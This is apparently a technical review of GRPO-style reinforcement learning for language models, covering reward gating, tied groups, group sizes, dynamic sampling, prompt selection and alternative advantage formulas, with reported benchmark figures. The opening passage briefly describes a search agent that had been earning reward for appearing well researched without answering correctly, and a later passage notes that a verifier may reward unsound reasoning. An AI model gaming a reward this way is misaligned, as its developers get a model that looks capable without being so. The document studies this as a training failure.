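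reward = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × side scores

The sigmoid function rises from 0.5 at F1 = 0 to 0.73 at F1 = 1. The gate is therefore 0.73 for a correct answer, 0.31 at F1 = 0.5 and 0 for a completely wrong answer, which no longer earns any reward for looking well researched.

The gate seems to have helped, but its benefit is hard to measure. In a later comparison, a run without the gate did not collapse but did worse. A run with only F1 collapsed after about 600 steps, with the agent making too many searches, so the side scores may also have helped keep training stable. Verma reports that two evaluations of the best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. This gap is unexplained and is larger than the drop in accuracy that led to the gate being added.

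Group scaling can also cancel much of the gate's effect. If eight answers all have an F1 of 0.1, the gate cuts their side scores to about 5% of their original size, but dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges them again. The division also enlarges side scores when all eight answers are correct. The gate reliably removes side scores only when F1 is exactly 0.

Verma's comparisons changed the gate but not the division, so they can't show how much group scaling contributed to the original failure. A developer could find out by resuming training from around step 500 with the ungated sum, once with the division and once without.

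The gate also can't help an agent that almost never succeeds. If F1 is 0 for every answer in a group, the rewards tie and the agent learns nothing from that group. For such tasks, Verma recommends first training on worked examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier prompts.

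## Choosing prompts and group sizes so that answers differ

A developer can get differing answers without changing the reward or the advantage formula. They can start with easier prompts, sample more answers per prompt, replace tied groups with new ones, predict which prompts will produce mixed groups, or help the model with prompts it can't solve. Most of these methods require extra computation, so ordinary GRPO has to get the same amount in a fair test.

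### Larger groups

For right-or-wrong rewards, the multiplier on a prompt's update is the group's standard deviation, sqrt(m × (1 − m)), where m is the share of correct answers in the group. In a very large group, m is almost equal to the model's success rate p. In a small group, m varies around p with a variance of p × (1 − p)/G. The square-root curve bends downwards, so this variation lowers the average multiplier. Bay and Yearick approximate the relative shortfall, e, as 1/(8 × G × p × (1 − p)). The group size needed for a given shortfall is therefore

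G = 1 / (8 × e × p × (1 − p))

The table gives the exact group sizes, with the formula's estimates in brackets:

| Chance of success | 90% of the large-group update | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 (5) | 11 (10) | 51 (50) |
| 30% or 70% | 9 (6) | 14 (12) | 61 (60) |
| 10% or 90% | 22 (14) | 36 (28) | 144 (139) |
| 5% or 95% | 42 (26) | 69 (53) | 273 (263) |

The formula fails for small groups on very easy or very hard prompts because it doesn't fully account for ties. With p = 0.05 and groups of eight, it predicts an update 67% as large as the large-group update, but the true figure is 54%.

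The law measures how closely the average update matches the large-group limit of GRPO with group scaling. It doesn't measure how much the model learns from each answer, so it doesn't imply that a hard prompt should get 69 answers. Without group scaling, the average update is (G − 1)/G of the true gradient at every success rate, so twenty answers give 95% of the true gradient whether the prompt is easy or hard.

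Larger groups also leave fewer answers for other prompts. On Big-Math, increasing the group size from eight to sixteen lowers the tie rate from 44% to 32%, but a fixed number of answers then yields about 40% fewer mixed groups. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with ordinary GRPO at three group sizes for the same number of steps. Accuracy was 40.9% with groups of eight, 41.0% with sixteen and 38.4% with 32.

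Some methods vary the group size by prompt. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example with four answers for an easier question and twelve for a harder one, instead of eight for each. If the success rates are 50% and 10%, this raises the expected number of groups with both correct and incorrect answers only from 1.56 to 1.59. *Knapsack RL* (2025) also divides a sampling budget unevenly between prompts and tracks the share of answers that contribute to the gradient.

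It is still unclear whether a budget should go to more prompts or to more answers per prompt. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* found no earlier comparison of selection methods that varied this split or tuned the learning rate for each configuration.

### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced dynamic sampling, which replaces tied groups before each update:

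1. Sample a batch of prompts and generate a group of answers to each. The main experiment used 512 prompts and 16 answers per prompt.
2. Score the answers and discard every group in which all are right or all are wrong.
3. Add the remaining groups to a buffer.
4. If the buffer doesn't yet hold a full batch, go back to the first step with new prompts.
5. Once the buffer is full, compute the advantages as usual and update the model.

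Qwen2.5-32B trained with ordinary GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. Four other changes, added one after another, raised the score to 42%, and dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50%. That was the largest single gain, but the experiment doesn't show how much dynamic sampling would add without the other changes.

Tied groups contribute nothing to the update, so refilling doesn't change its average direction. If a share T of groups tie, refilling multiplies every prompt's average contribution by the same factor, 1/(1 − T). Adam, the optimizer used in these experiments, largely cancels a constant factor like this. The main benefit is probably less noise, because every group in the batch now contributes, much as if the batch were larger.

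Most of the groups that dynamic sampling keeps come from prompts of medium difficulty. With groups of eight, it keeps 99% of groups from prompts with a 50% success rate but only 34% from prompts with a 5% success rate. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases training towards a narrow band of prompts, and instead samples more answers to harder ones. But ordinary GRPO learns from the same kinds of groups in the same proportions, so dynamic sampling neither lowers nor raises hard prompts' share of the groups used for learning.

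Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) make a different objection in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, that the filter strengthens penalties more than rewards on hard prompts. With a 10% success rate and groups of eight, filtering makes the average advantage of a wrong answer 1.92 times as large but hardly changes the average for a correct answer. The arithmetic is right, but the average rises only because the filter removes wrong answers whose advantages were zero. It leaves the advantages in mixed groups unchanged. Their remedy doubles the advantages of correct answers when fewer than half of a group's answers are correct. It raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks by about five points on each of two models, so giving rare successes more weight may help for some other reason.

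At a tie rate of T, filling a batch with untied groups requires generating 1/(1 − T) times as many groups on average, or 1.8 times as many at 44% and five times as many at 80%. Bay and Yearick's simulation needed 3.5 times as many. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which presents a model for school mathematics, generated up to three to nine times as many answers per batch. Some were usable but didn't fit in the batch, so they were saved for the next one.

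*DAPO* reports that dynamic sampling had little effect on total training time, partly because the model needed fewer updates and partly because the longest answers take up most of the generation time when the software waits for every answer to finish. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, dynamic sampling added over 25% to the time per step and held accuracy back after about step 75. The paper suggests that the filter can remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave only worse ones to compare, but this can't happen in DAPO's procedure, which keeps or discards whole groups.

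Dynamic sampling doesn't reduce inflation in the groups it keeps. A filter that removes only exact ties in the total reward keeps nearly tied groups. DAPO avoids one form of this problem because its filter counts correct answers, so it discards groups whose answers are all correct even if a length penalty gives them different rewards. This check isn't possible with graded rewards that have no clear line between right and wrong.

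### Predicting which prompts will be useful

Choosing prompts before sampling avoids generating answers that would be discarded. Developers can do this once, before training, as Olmo 3's did by removing prompts that were too easy or too hard. But a prompt's difficulty changes as the model learns, so other methods update the selection during training.

The simplest of these use each prompt's recent results. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained models to call software tools, a setting in which only about 20% of prompts produced differing rewards. For most of training, if a prompt's answers were all correct in one pass through the data, there was an over 80% chance that they would all be correct in the next, so the researchers skipped such prompts. They also updated the model on only some of the sampled answers,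 chosen to make the rewards differ as much as possible. With both changes, training reached comparable performance 1.7 times as fast on single-turn tasks and 2.6 times as fast on multi-turn tasks. Updates took three to five times as much computation as sampling, so updating on fewer answers may account for much of the speedup.

Other methods predict the model's success rate on each prompt and favour prompts where it is near one half. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested this idea on six small models at matched compute. They gave each method the same total number of tokens to generate, including tokens in discarded groups, and compared accuracy when the budget ran out. They also compared methods at equal training time on the same hardware. These controls matter because a method can look better per update and still do worse once all its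 compute is counted, as a finer reward did in the same study. Singh and colleagues wrote down their main predictions in advance and repeated most comparisons with many random seeds.

At each step, the filter draws 24 candidate mathematics problems. The model reads each problem, and a simple regression on its internal activations predicts its success without any generated text. The model then trains on the six problems whose predicted success is nearest one half and on two others chosen at random.

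At equal tokens, the filter raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. At equal training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Choosing eight of the same 24 candidates at random did no better than ordinary GRPO, so the gains didn't come from drawing more problems. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same range of problems. In the same study, dynamic sampling scored 1.8 points lower than ordinary GRPO at equal tokens, because the groups it discarded used some of those tokens.

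The filter raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting at the standard learning rate, but accuracy rose only in some, so fewer ties did not explain where the filter worked. The gains appeared mainly when the candidates' average predicted success was below one half, so that the filter shifted training towards easier problems. This rule held in five of six tests planned in advance, but four of those five were predictions of no gain, which was the more common result anyway. The best evidence comes from two of those four, in which Singh and colleagues aimed the filter at a predicted success of 25% instead of 50%, and the gain disappeared on both models that had shown one.

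A higher learning rate worked almost as well as the filter. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO matched the filter almost exactly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a constant doubled rate lowered accuracy, but a rate that started at double and gradually fell to zero came within half a point of the filter. Training Qwen3-0.6B for twice as long shrank the filter's lead from 1.9 points to 0.5. In these experiments, prompt selection mostly made the model learn faster early on.

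Goldilocks RL (Mahrooghi et al.) predicts the standard deviation of a group's rewards instead of the success rate. Both measures favor questions the model solves half the time, but they differ when the prediction is uncertain. Suppose a question's success rate is equally likely to be 5% or 95%. Its predicted standard deviation is only 0.22, compared with 0.5 for a question the model solves half the time, even though the predicted success rate is 50% for both.

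A separate 0.6-billion-parameter model makes the predictions and keeps learning from the latest results. In the main experiments, the software picked the best of eight random candidates 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained five models on a collection of over three million mathematics problems and compared Goldilocks with ordinary GRPO and with Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL), which favours prompts near a target success rate:

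| Model | GRPO | PCL | Goldilocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0% | 14.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 37.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0% | 53.9% | 56.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 40.1% | 38.4% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 50.6% | 52.6% |

The learning rate was tuned for GRPO first, so a slow baseline is less likely to explain these gains. All methods used eight GPUs, but Goldilocks and PCL reserved one for the predictor and so trained on an eighth fewer answers per step. The table compares accuracy after equal numbers of steps, but in a comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, Goldilocks also reached GRPO's accuracy with fewer generated tokens.

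On a smaller collection of about 50,000 problems, Goldilocks beat GRPO by 0.3 to 4.5 points. The model trained on each problem more often in this setting, and a method that used each problem's past results scored 38.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, against 36.0% for Goldilocks. Predicting from the text of a question is therefore most useful when the collection is too large to train on each question often.

### Help with prompts the model cannot solve

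*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* points out that better prompt selection can't produce an update from a prompt the model never solves. The model first needs help to produce a correct answer, such as a hint in the prompt that gives a relevant concept, a concrete step or the beginning of a reference solution. If the hint makes even one answer succeed, the group is no longer tied.

The model may learn to rely on the hint. Training with the hint in the prompt makes the successful answer more likely when the hint is present, but not necessarily when it is absent. The model may also copy the solution from the hint instead of learning to find it. One safeguard is to update the probability of the answer given the original prompt, and to correct for the model having generated the answer with the hint.

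Ding (2026), in *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)*, puts the help in temporary weights instead of the prompt. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that software can attach to a model and train while the main weights stay fixed. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, and the software finds the prompts with no correct answer.
2. The software briefly trains an adapter on reference solutions to those prompts.
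3. The model answers the prompts again with the adapter attached.
4. Each correct new answer replaces a failed one, and the software recomputes the advantages.
5. GRPO updates only the main weights, and the software discards the adapter.

For a replacement answer, the ratio in GRPO's update divides each token's probability under the main model by its probability with the adapter attached. Tokens that are likely only with the adapter therefore have a small ratio and contribute little to the update. This keeps the update closer to what the main model might write by itself, but weakens learning where the adapter helped most.

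The second attempt produced at least one correct answer in 43% of 10,864 groups whose first answers were all wrong. Only 5.8% of the new answers were correct, so a group that improved often had just one correct answer. Some of these successes might have occurred without the adapter. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, drawing another sixteen answers produces at least one correct answer 56% of the time. Ding didn't test resampling without the adapter.

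Ding trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without the adapter, using five seeds for each. The best scores during training, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and four different numbers of attempts, were 59.9% with LSPO and 56.1% without it. Ding tested the main model without the adapter, so the gain didn't depend on using it at test time. However, the comparison matched only the number of training steps and didn't count the computation LSPO used to train the adapter and generate extra answers. Neither version used dynamic sampling.

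The prompt contains no hint for the model to copy, but the adapter could still memorize part of a solution. The verifier might then reward a correct final answer reached through unsound reasoning. A developer can check whether the model has learned by measuring its unaided success on the rescued prompts later in training. LSPO also requires full worked solutions, which many datasets lack.

### A budget for a prompt with a 5% success rate

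Suppose a developer can sample 64 answers to a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time. The developer could use larger groups, refill the batch when groups tie, or skip the prompt. One way to compare these options is by the size of the average update relative to its random error.

Without group scaling, the average update is proportional to p × (1 − p) × (G − 1)/G. If the accidental parts of the answers' gradients are independent and equally large, the variance of the random error is proportional to the same quantity divided by the number of answers, N. The square of the average update divided by this variance is then proportional to

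N × p × (1 − p) × (G − 1)/G

This measure works like a sample size, since doubling the number of answers doubles it. The table sets it to 1 for eight ordinary groups of eight. It assumes that 44% of groups from other prompts tie and that correct and incorrect answers' gradients differ equally on every prompt:

| Choice | Answers generated | Expected mixed groups | Signal relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
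| Eight groups of 8 | 64 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| One group of 64 | 64 | 0.96 | 1.1 |
| Eight groups of 8, with tied groups refilled from other prompts | about 140 | 8, including 2.7 from this prompt | 1.0 from this prompt |
| Skip it and use eight groups of 8 on a prompt with a 50% success rate | 64 | 7.9 | 5.3 |

The group of 64 rarely ties, but it improves the signal by only about an eighth, or 8% with group scaling. Both arrangements average 3.2 correct answers and have a 4% chance of producing none. Refilling adds about 76 answers from other prompts, which makes the whole update less noisy but teaches the model nothing more about this prompt.

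Skipping a hard prompt is the best use of the budget if more suitable prompts are available, but it should be temporary because the prompt becomes more useful as the model improves. At a 20% success rate, each answer is worth 3.4 times as much by this measure as at 5%. Wolfe quotes Lambert's advice to include questions of every difficulty in each batch, from trivial to nearly impossible. Choosing some prompts at random is a simple way to keep returning to hard ones. Singh and colleagues chose two of every eight prompts at random, and Mahrooghi and colleagues one in five.

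## Changing how the advantage is computed

Developers can also keep the same prompts and answers but change the formula that turns rewards into advantages. Some changes stop group scaling from inflating small differences in reward, while others produce an update from tied groups.

Two groups of eight answers are enough to compare the formulas. In the all-wrong group, every answer earns 0. In the nearly tied group, every answer is correct, but seven earn 1 and one earns 0.99 because of untidy formatting. Ordinary GRPO gives every answer in the all-wrong group an advantage of 0. In the nearly tied group, it gives the untidy answer −2.65 and the others +0.38.

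### Leaving out the division

Dr. GRPO uses the centred rewards without dividing them by the group's standard deviation. The advantages in the all-wrong group are still zero. In the nearly tied group, the untidy answer gets −0.00875 and the others get +0.00125, so the penalty stays proportional to the lost 0.01. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, note that DeepSeek-V3.2 also leaves out the division.

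The drawback is that rewards no longer share a common scale. A reward that runs from −3 to 3 produces advantages six times as large as one that runs from 0 to 1. This may explain a failure Liu and colleagues saw when training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools. The model earned between −3 and 3 for calling the right tools and 0 or 1 for using the required format. They trained it five times with each method, for 100 steps with groups of four. On a standard test, the model used the correct format 76.3% of the time with group scaling and 0% without it, although accuracy was nearly the same (30.2% with scaling and 29.3% without).

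They take this as a sign of unstable training, but the difference in scale is a simpler explanation. Suppose the answers in one group tie on tool calls and half of them have the right format. With group scaling, that group has as much effect as one whose tool-call scores are split between −3 and 3. Without group scaling, it has one-sixth of the effect, so the model learns much less about formatting. Inflation was useful here because the model still had to learn formatting. A developer who drops group scaling therefore has to choose the scale of each reward deliberately, and usually has to retune the learning rate.

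### Dividing by the batch's standard deviation

Batch scaling still subtracts each group's mean, but divides by the standard deviation of the centred rewards over the whole batch. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) gives REINFORCE++ as an example of normalizing advantages globally instead of within each group. All groups share one divisor, so a small reward difference in one group stays small compared with a large one in another. If the batch's standard deviation is 0.3, the untidy answer gets an advantage of −0.03, and every answer in the all-wrong group still gets zero.

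With batch scaling, the size of an advantage depends on the other groups in the batch. Tied groups add zeros to the centred rewards, which lowers the standard deviation and enlarges the advantages in the remaining groups. If the tie rate rises from 44% to 90% and the mixed groups stay the same, their advantages become 2.4 times as large. The larger advantages keep the updates from fading as ties become common, but each update is noisier because it depends on fewer answers.

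Batch scaling also doesn't protect against inflation if no group in the batch contains a real difference. If all 64 groups in a batch look like the nearly tied group, the untidy answers get an advantage of −2.65, as in GRPO. If one of the 64 groups is instead evenly split between right and wrong answers, the penalty in the others falls to −0.14. Batch scaling prevented the collapse in Wang's household-task experiments, where some groups still contained successes. It would be less reliable for a model that almost never succeeds or one that has mastered nearly all its prompts.

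### Scaling each reward separately

GDPO, from NVIDIA, is meant for training with several rewards at once. Liu and colleagues start with a group of two answers, each scored on two right-or-wrong rewards. If one answer satisfies neither requirement and the other satisfies one, the total rewards are 0 and 1. If the other answer satisfies both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases (using the sample standard deviation), although the gap between the totals is twice as large in the second.

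GDPO standardizes each reward within the group, adds the results and then applies batch scaling to the sum:

A_i = w_1 × A_i1 + w_2 × A_i2 + …

Here A_i1 is answer i's advantage on the first reward alone, and w_1 is that reward's weight. With equal weights, the two pairs of answers get advantages of ±0.71 and ±1.41 before batch scaling. Leaving out the division would also give the two pairs different advantages, but Liu and colleagues show that GDPO produces many more distinct sets of advantages as the number of answers or rewards grows.

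Having more distinct advantages is not necessarily better, and GDPO gives nonzero advantages to fewer tied groups than the paper suggests. In the paper's example, three answers score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. The paper states that GDPO would not, but the second reward is 1 minus the first, so their standardized values cancel exactly. With two equally weighted right-or-wrong rewards, this happens whenever all the totals tie. GDPO can give such groups nonzero advantages only if there are more rewards or finer scores.

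GDPO can also inflate formatting differences in groups that don't tie on correctness. Suppose four answers in a group of eight are correct, all rewards have equal weight, and the only untidy answer is correct. That answer gets +1 for correctness and −2.65 for formatting, a total of −1.65. A tidy wrong answer gets −1 and +0.38, a total of −0.62, so training discourages the untidy correct answer more than the tidy wrong one.

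The weights can prevent this, because GDPO applies them after standardizing, so group scaling can't cancel them. A weight of 0.01 on formatting cuts the untidy answer's penalty to about −0.03. Multiplying the formatting reward itself by 0.01 would have no effect, so a developer who switches from a summed reward to GDPO should move the coefficients out of the rewards and into the weights.

In the tool-calling experiments, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.2% to 40.9% on a three-billion-parameter one. Liu and colleagues also trained three models on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens:

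| Model | AIME 2024 before training | GRPO | GDPO | Answers over the limit, GRPO | Answers over the limit, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods were less accurate than the untrained model on this contest, but GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO and shortened the answers more. Accuracy rose when the 7-billion-parameter model earned the length reward only for correct answers, reaching 57.7% with GDPO and 53.3% with GRPO. Lowering the weight of the original length reward to 0.5 made little difference with either method. On programming problems with three rewards, programs from the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's had fewer bugs.

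An outside comparison found less benefit. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, trained three small models to answer science questions in a required format. GDPO scored 3.5 points higher overall than GRPO with summed rewards on one model, level with it on another and 0.7 points lower on the third. The 3.5-point gain came from better formatting, not more correct answers. However, this was not a test of NVIDIA's full method, because their formula standardizes the final sum within each group instead of over the batch. In a group of two, that makes the advantages ±0.71 again, whatever the size of the gap between the two sums.

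Verma tried a similar idea on the search agent and considers it a failure. The method, Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, is also abbreviated GDPO but is different from NVIDIA's. It standardized the five parts of the agent's reward separately. Verma tried four versions, and none matched the earlier agent, which was trained on the sum of the five parts. One was unstable, another ran out of memory around step 213, and a third had learned nothing by about step 250.

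Verma blames correlations between the parts. An agent that searches well also tends to search more, so it gains on one part and loses on another. But the plain sum contains the same conflict. The difference is that separate scaling changes the weight of each part, and four side scores can easily outweigh F1. This fits Verma's other diagnosis, that the correctness signal was diluted. Verma gives no accuracy figures for the failed versions, so they suggest the weights need care but don't show how well GDPO itself works.

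### The Sign advantage

Other formulas aim to learn from tied groups. The simplest, the Sign advantage, replaces the group's mean with a fixed reference of one half:

A_i = 2 × r_i − 1

A correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and a wrong one gets −1, so every answer in the all-wrong group gets −1. In the nearly tied group, the untidy answer gets +0.98 and the others get +1, so the small difference between them is not inflated. SignBalance, despite its name, still gives every answer in a tied group an advantage of zero.

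Nie and colleagues compared this formula with a group-mean baseline on GSM8K, using Qwen3.5-9B and 200 training steps. With groups of four, Sign reached 73.8% and the baseline 28.4%, averaged over seven random seeds each. With groups of eight, Sign reached 85.8% over five seeds and the baseline 81.7% over seven. They also sampled many answers to 200 of the questions from one trained model per method:

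| Model | Accuracy with the most likely tokens, G = 4 | Pass@1 when sampling | Pass@100 when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.5% | 81.4% | 97.2% |
| Group-mean baseline | 28.4% | 85.3% | 99.0% |
| Sign | 73.8% | 93.2% | 99.4% |

Sign raised pass@1 by 11.9 points over the untrained model, but pass@100 by only 2.2. Nie and colleagues conclude that Sign mostly made existing solutions easier to find. Compared with the group-mean baseline, Sign gained 7.9 points on pass@1 and 0.4 on pass@100.

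The table also gives reason to doubt the 45-point gap. The untrained model scored 25.5% when it always chose its most likely token but 81.4% when it sampled at random. Sampling alone is unlikely to raise the score that much, so the two tests probably differed in some other way, such as the length limit or the program that extracted the final answer. If so, much of the gap may come from the model learning to finish answers in the expected form rather than getting better at mathematics.

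The results on other tasks are less clear. On MATH-500, Sign led by five points in a single run with groups of four but trailed by three points over three seeds with groups of eight. Sign improved Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B by 11 and 18 points over their untrained versions, but there was no GRPO run for comparison. A two-billion-parameter model did not improve.

### Why Sign might work

Nie and colleagues attribute the gain to Sign's ability to learn from tied groups. They prove that its updates from groups with only wrong answers raise the chance of success on average. Each update makes the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for all other answers, including correct ones. On average, these groups contribute (1 − p)^(G − 1) × ∇p to the update, where p is the chance of success, G is the group size, and ∇p is the direction that raises p fastest.

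The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that GRPO was missing anything. Counting all groups, Sign's average update is 2 × ∇p. Subtracting the group's mean gives 0.75 × ∇p at G = 4, in the same direction, even with tied groups counted as zeros. (Both results leave out clipping and any division by answer length.)

Group scaling in the baseline doesn't explain the gap either. Nie and colleagues call their baseline DrGRPO, but unlike Dr. GRPO, it divides by the group's standard deviation. At G = 4, this makes its average update 1.4 to 1.5 times ∇p at every success rate, so it favours hard prompts only slightly. Sign's average update is just 1.3 to 1.4 times as large as the baseline's.

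Lower noise is an even less likely cause. By the measure used earlier to compare sampling budgets, Sign and the baseline have the same signal-to-noise ratio on a prompt with a 25% success rate, but at 5% Sign's ratio is a quarter of the baseline's. Sign's reference of one half is far from the usual reward of nearly zero, so Sign pushes hard against every common wrong answer, and these pushes have to cancel out.

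The amount of movement in 200 steps is a better candidate. Each step used four groups, and 69% of groups tied in the logged baseline run. If ties were independent, all four groups would have tied in about 23% of steps, leaving no gradient, whereas every step with Sign had one. Sign's raw gradients would also have been about twice as long on average if noise dominated them, although optimizers such as Adam offset much of a constant difference in length. Nie and colleagues report no comparison of learning rates and acknowledge that the baseline might have partly caught up with more training.

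Results with TASA, another of the paper's formulas, suggest that tied groups did matter in some way. TASA gives each answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of only −1/4 at G = 4. Its average update at a 25% success rate was smaller than the baseline's (1.02 against 1.43 times ∇p), yet it reached 45.9%. Pushing against every failed answer may have moved the model away from a poor initial habit, such as an answer format that the checker rejected.

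The baseline's jump from 28.4% to 81.7% with groups of eight is inconclusive, because those runs also doubled the number of batches accumulated per update and cut the maximum answer length from 256 tokens to 192. A better test would compare Sign against unscaled, mean-centred rewards, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. A further run could apply Sign only in mixed groups. If it did as well as full Sign, the tied groups would not be responsible for Sign's gain over the baseline.

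### Virtual rewards

AVSPO, from He and colleagues, adds made-up rewards to tied groups and leaves mixed groups unchanged. These "virtual samples" have no text and only change the mean and standard deviation used to compute the real answers' advantages. AVSPO adds them when the batch's tie rate exceeds a threshold that adapts during training.

The number of virtual rewards, K, is the group size times the square root of the tie rate, rounded up. In groups of eight, tie rates from 40% to 56% give K = 6. For an all-wrong group, the virtual rewards fall in equal steps from an anchor of 0.1:

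0.1, 0.083, 0.067, 0.05, 0.033, 0.017

Together with the eight real zeros, they have a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.0344. Every real answer therefore gets an advantage of −0.025/0.0344, or −0.73. The size of the anchor doesn't affect this result, because raising it from 0.1 to 10 would multiply both the mean and the standard deviation by 100.

In an all-correct group, the virtual rewards run from 6/7 down to 1/7, and every real answer gets an advantage of +0.73. AVSPO is therefore equivalent to using Sign at about three-quarters strength in tied groups and GRPO in the others. With other values of K, the strength ranges from 0.35 to 0.81. The virtual rewards add no information about which answers are better, since all eight real answers get the same advantage.

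On a prompt with a 5% success rate, these extra pushes make the average update about 20% larger than GRPO's, but they also add enough noise that the signal-to-noise ratio, measured as before, falls by nearly 30%. AVSPO doesn't change the nearly tied group, because the threshold for detecting a tie is far below the effect of losing 0.01.

He and colleagues trained six Qwen2.5 models on 500 mathematics problems. For every model, AVSPO's average score over seven benchmarks was about 4 to 6 points higher than GRPO's, though it generated no more answers. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it raised MATH-500 accuracy from 58.6% to 67.2% over five seeds. Adding virtual rewards only to all-wrong groups gave 63.2%, and adding them only to all-correct groups gave 60.8%.

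On GSM8K, AVSPO's advantage over GRPO was mostly that it lowered accuracy less. GRPO left all six models worse than before training, and AVSPO left five of them worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 86.3% to 65.3% with GRPO and to 69.7% with AVSPO.

AVSPO also reportedly cut the tie rate by 58% to 63%, but this figure probably counts groups as untied once they contain virtual rewards. When the program added virtual rewards only to all-correct groups, the share of such groups fell from 15.2% to 4.2%, even though making correct answers more likely should not make all-correct groups rarer.

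Discarding tied groups without replacing them raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 accuracy from 65.0% to 67.1%. Dynamic sampling reached 68.3% with 1.8 times as much sampling, and AVSPO reached 74.1%. The tied groups had contributed nothing to the reward gradient, so discarding them most likely made the average gradient larger by taking it over only the remaining groups. The 2.1-point gain is small for three seeds, but it suggests that step size could also account for part of AVSPO's gain.

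### Crediting uncertain tokens

*No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) presents RL-ZVP, a method that rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones even when the whole group ties. The amount varies within each answer, depending on the model's entropy at each token. Entropy is high where the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens and low where it puts nearly all of it on one. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) describes the method as an attempt to give high-entropy tokens a higher advantage. When rewards in a group differ, according to *No Prompt Left Behind*, RL-ZVP uses the ordinary GRPO formula, so it doesn't reduce inflation.

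The idea is that a model makes its important choices at uncertain tokens, and much of the remaining text follows from those choices. Using entropy gives different parts of a tied answer different credit, which Sign and AVSPO cannot do. But entropy doesn't measure correctness. A model can assign high probability to a false step or split probability between two harmless phrasings, so entropy does not reliably show where a failed solution went wrong.

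Le and colleagues report that RL-ZVP improved on GRPO by up to 8.61 points in accuracy and 7.77 points in pass rate across six mathematics benchmarks. They also found that it consistently outperformed methods that discard tied groups.

*Beyond Entropy* tests a rival method, CPO, which replaces entropy with a contrast-based estimate of whether each token is correct. CPO scored 3.2 points higher on average when both methods trained only on tied groups. This suggests that the choice of tokens matters, though the comparison comes from CPO's developers. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a training procedure with RL-ZVP raised a 0.8-billion-parameter model from 25.2% to 29.0% on language tasks and a 2-billion-parameter model from 45.3% to 47.5%. Those gains are relative to the untrained models, and the procedure also reused prompts from a replay buffer, so the results don't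 isolate the effect of the entropy formula. The same paper describes LENS, which penalizes wrong answers more when the model is more confident in them.

### Baselines from past batches

The baseline can also come from the model's earlier results. If the model has been solving a prompt half the time, eight failures are worse than expected and get negative advantages. Single-stream policy optimization (SPO), which Xu and Ding introduced in 2025, works this way. As Nie and colleagues describe it, SPO replaces the group's mean with a value that the program updates throughout training.

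BV-Blend, by Chang, Wu and Chang (2026), in *BV-Blend*, combines past and present rewards. Before training, it sorts prompts into clusters of similar meaning. During training, it keeps a moving average of the mean and variance of each cluster's rewards. If w is the weight given to the past, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − b) / s

b = w × past mean + (1 − w) × group mean

s = sqrt(w × past variance + (1 − w) × group variance)

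The weight w approaches 1 as the estimate of the past mean becomes more certain. Suppose a cluster's past success rate is 20%, its variance is 0.16 and w is 0.5. In the all-wrong group, the baseline b is 0.1 and the divisor s is 0.28, so every answer gets an advantage of −0.35. In the nearly tied group, the untidy answer gets +1.38 and the others get +1.42. The past variance prevents the inflation by keeping the divisor from shrinking.

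An accurate baseline has a clear advantage over Sign's fixed baseline of one half, because it pushes weakly against common failures and strongly towards rare successes. But for right-or-wrong rewards, it can improve only modestly on subtracting the group's mean, which already achieves (G − 1)/G of what a perfect baseline would, measured by signal relative to noise. Switching to a perfect baseline is therefore equivalent to sampling 14% more answers at G = 8, or a third more at G = 4. This gain is the same however many groups tie, so a high tie rate can make a better baseline seem more useful than it would be.

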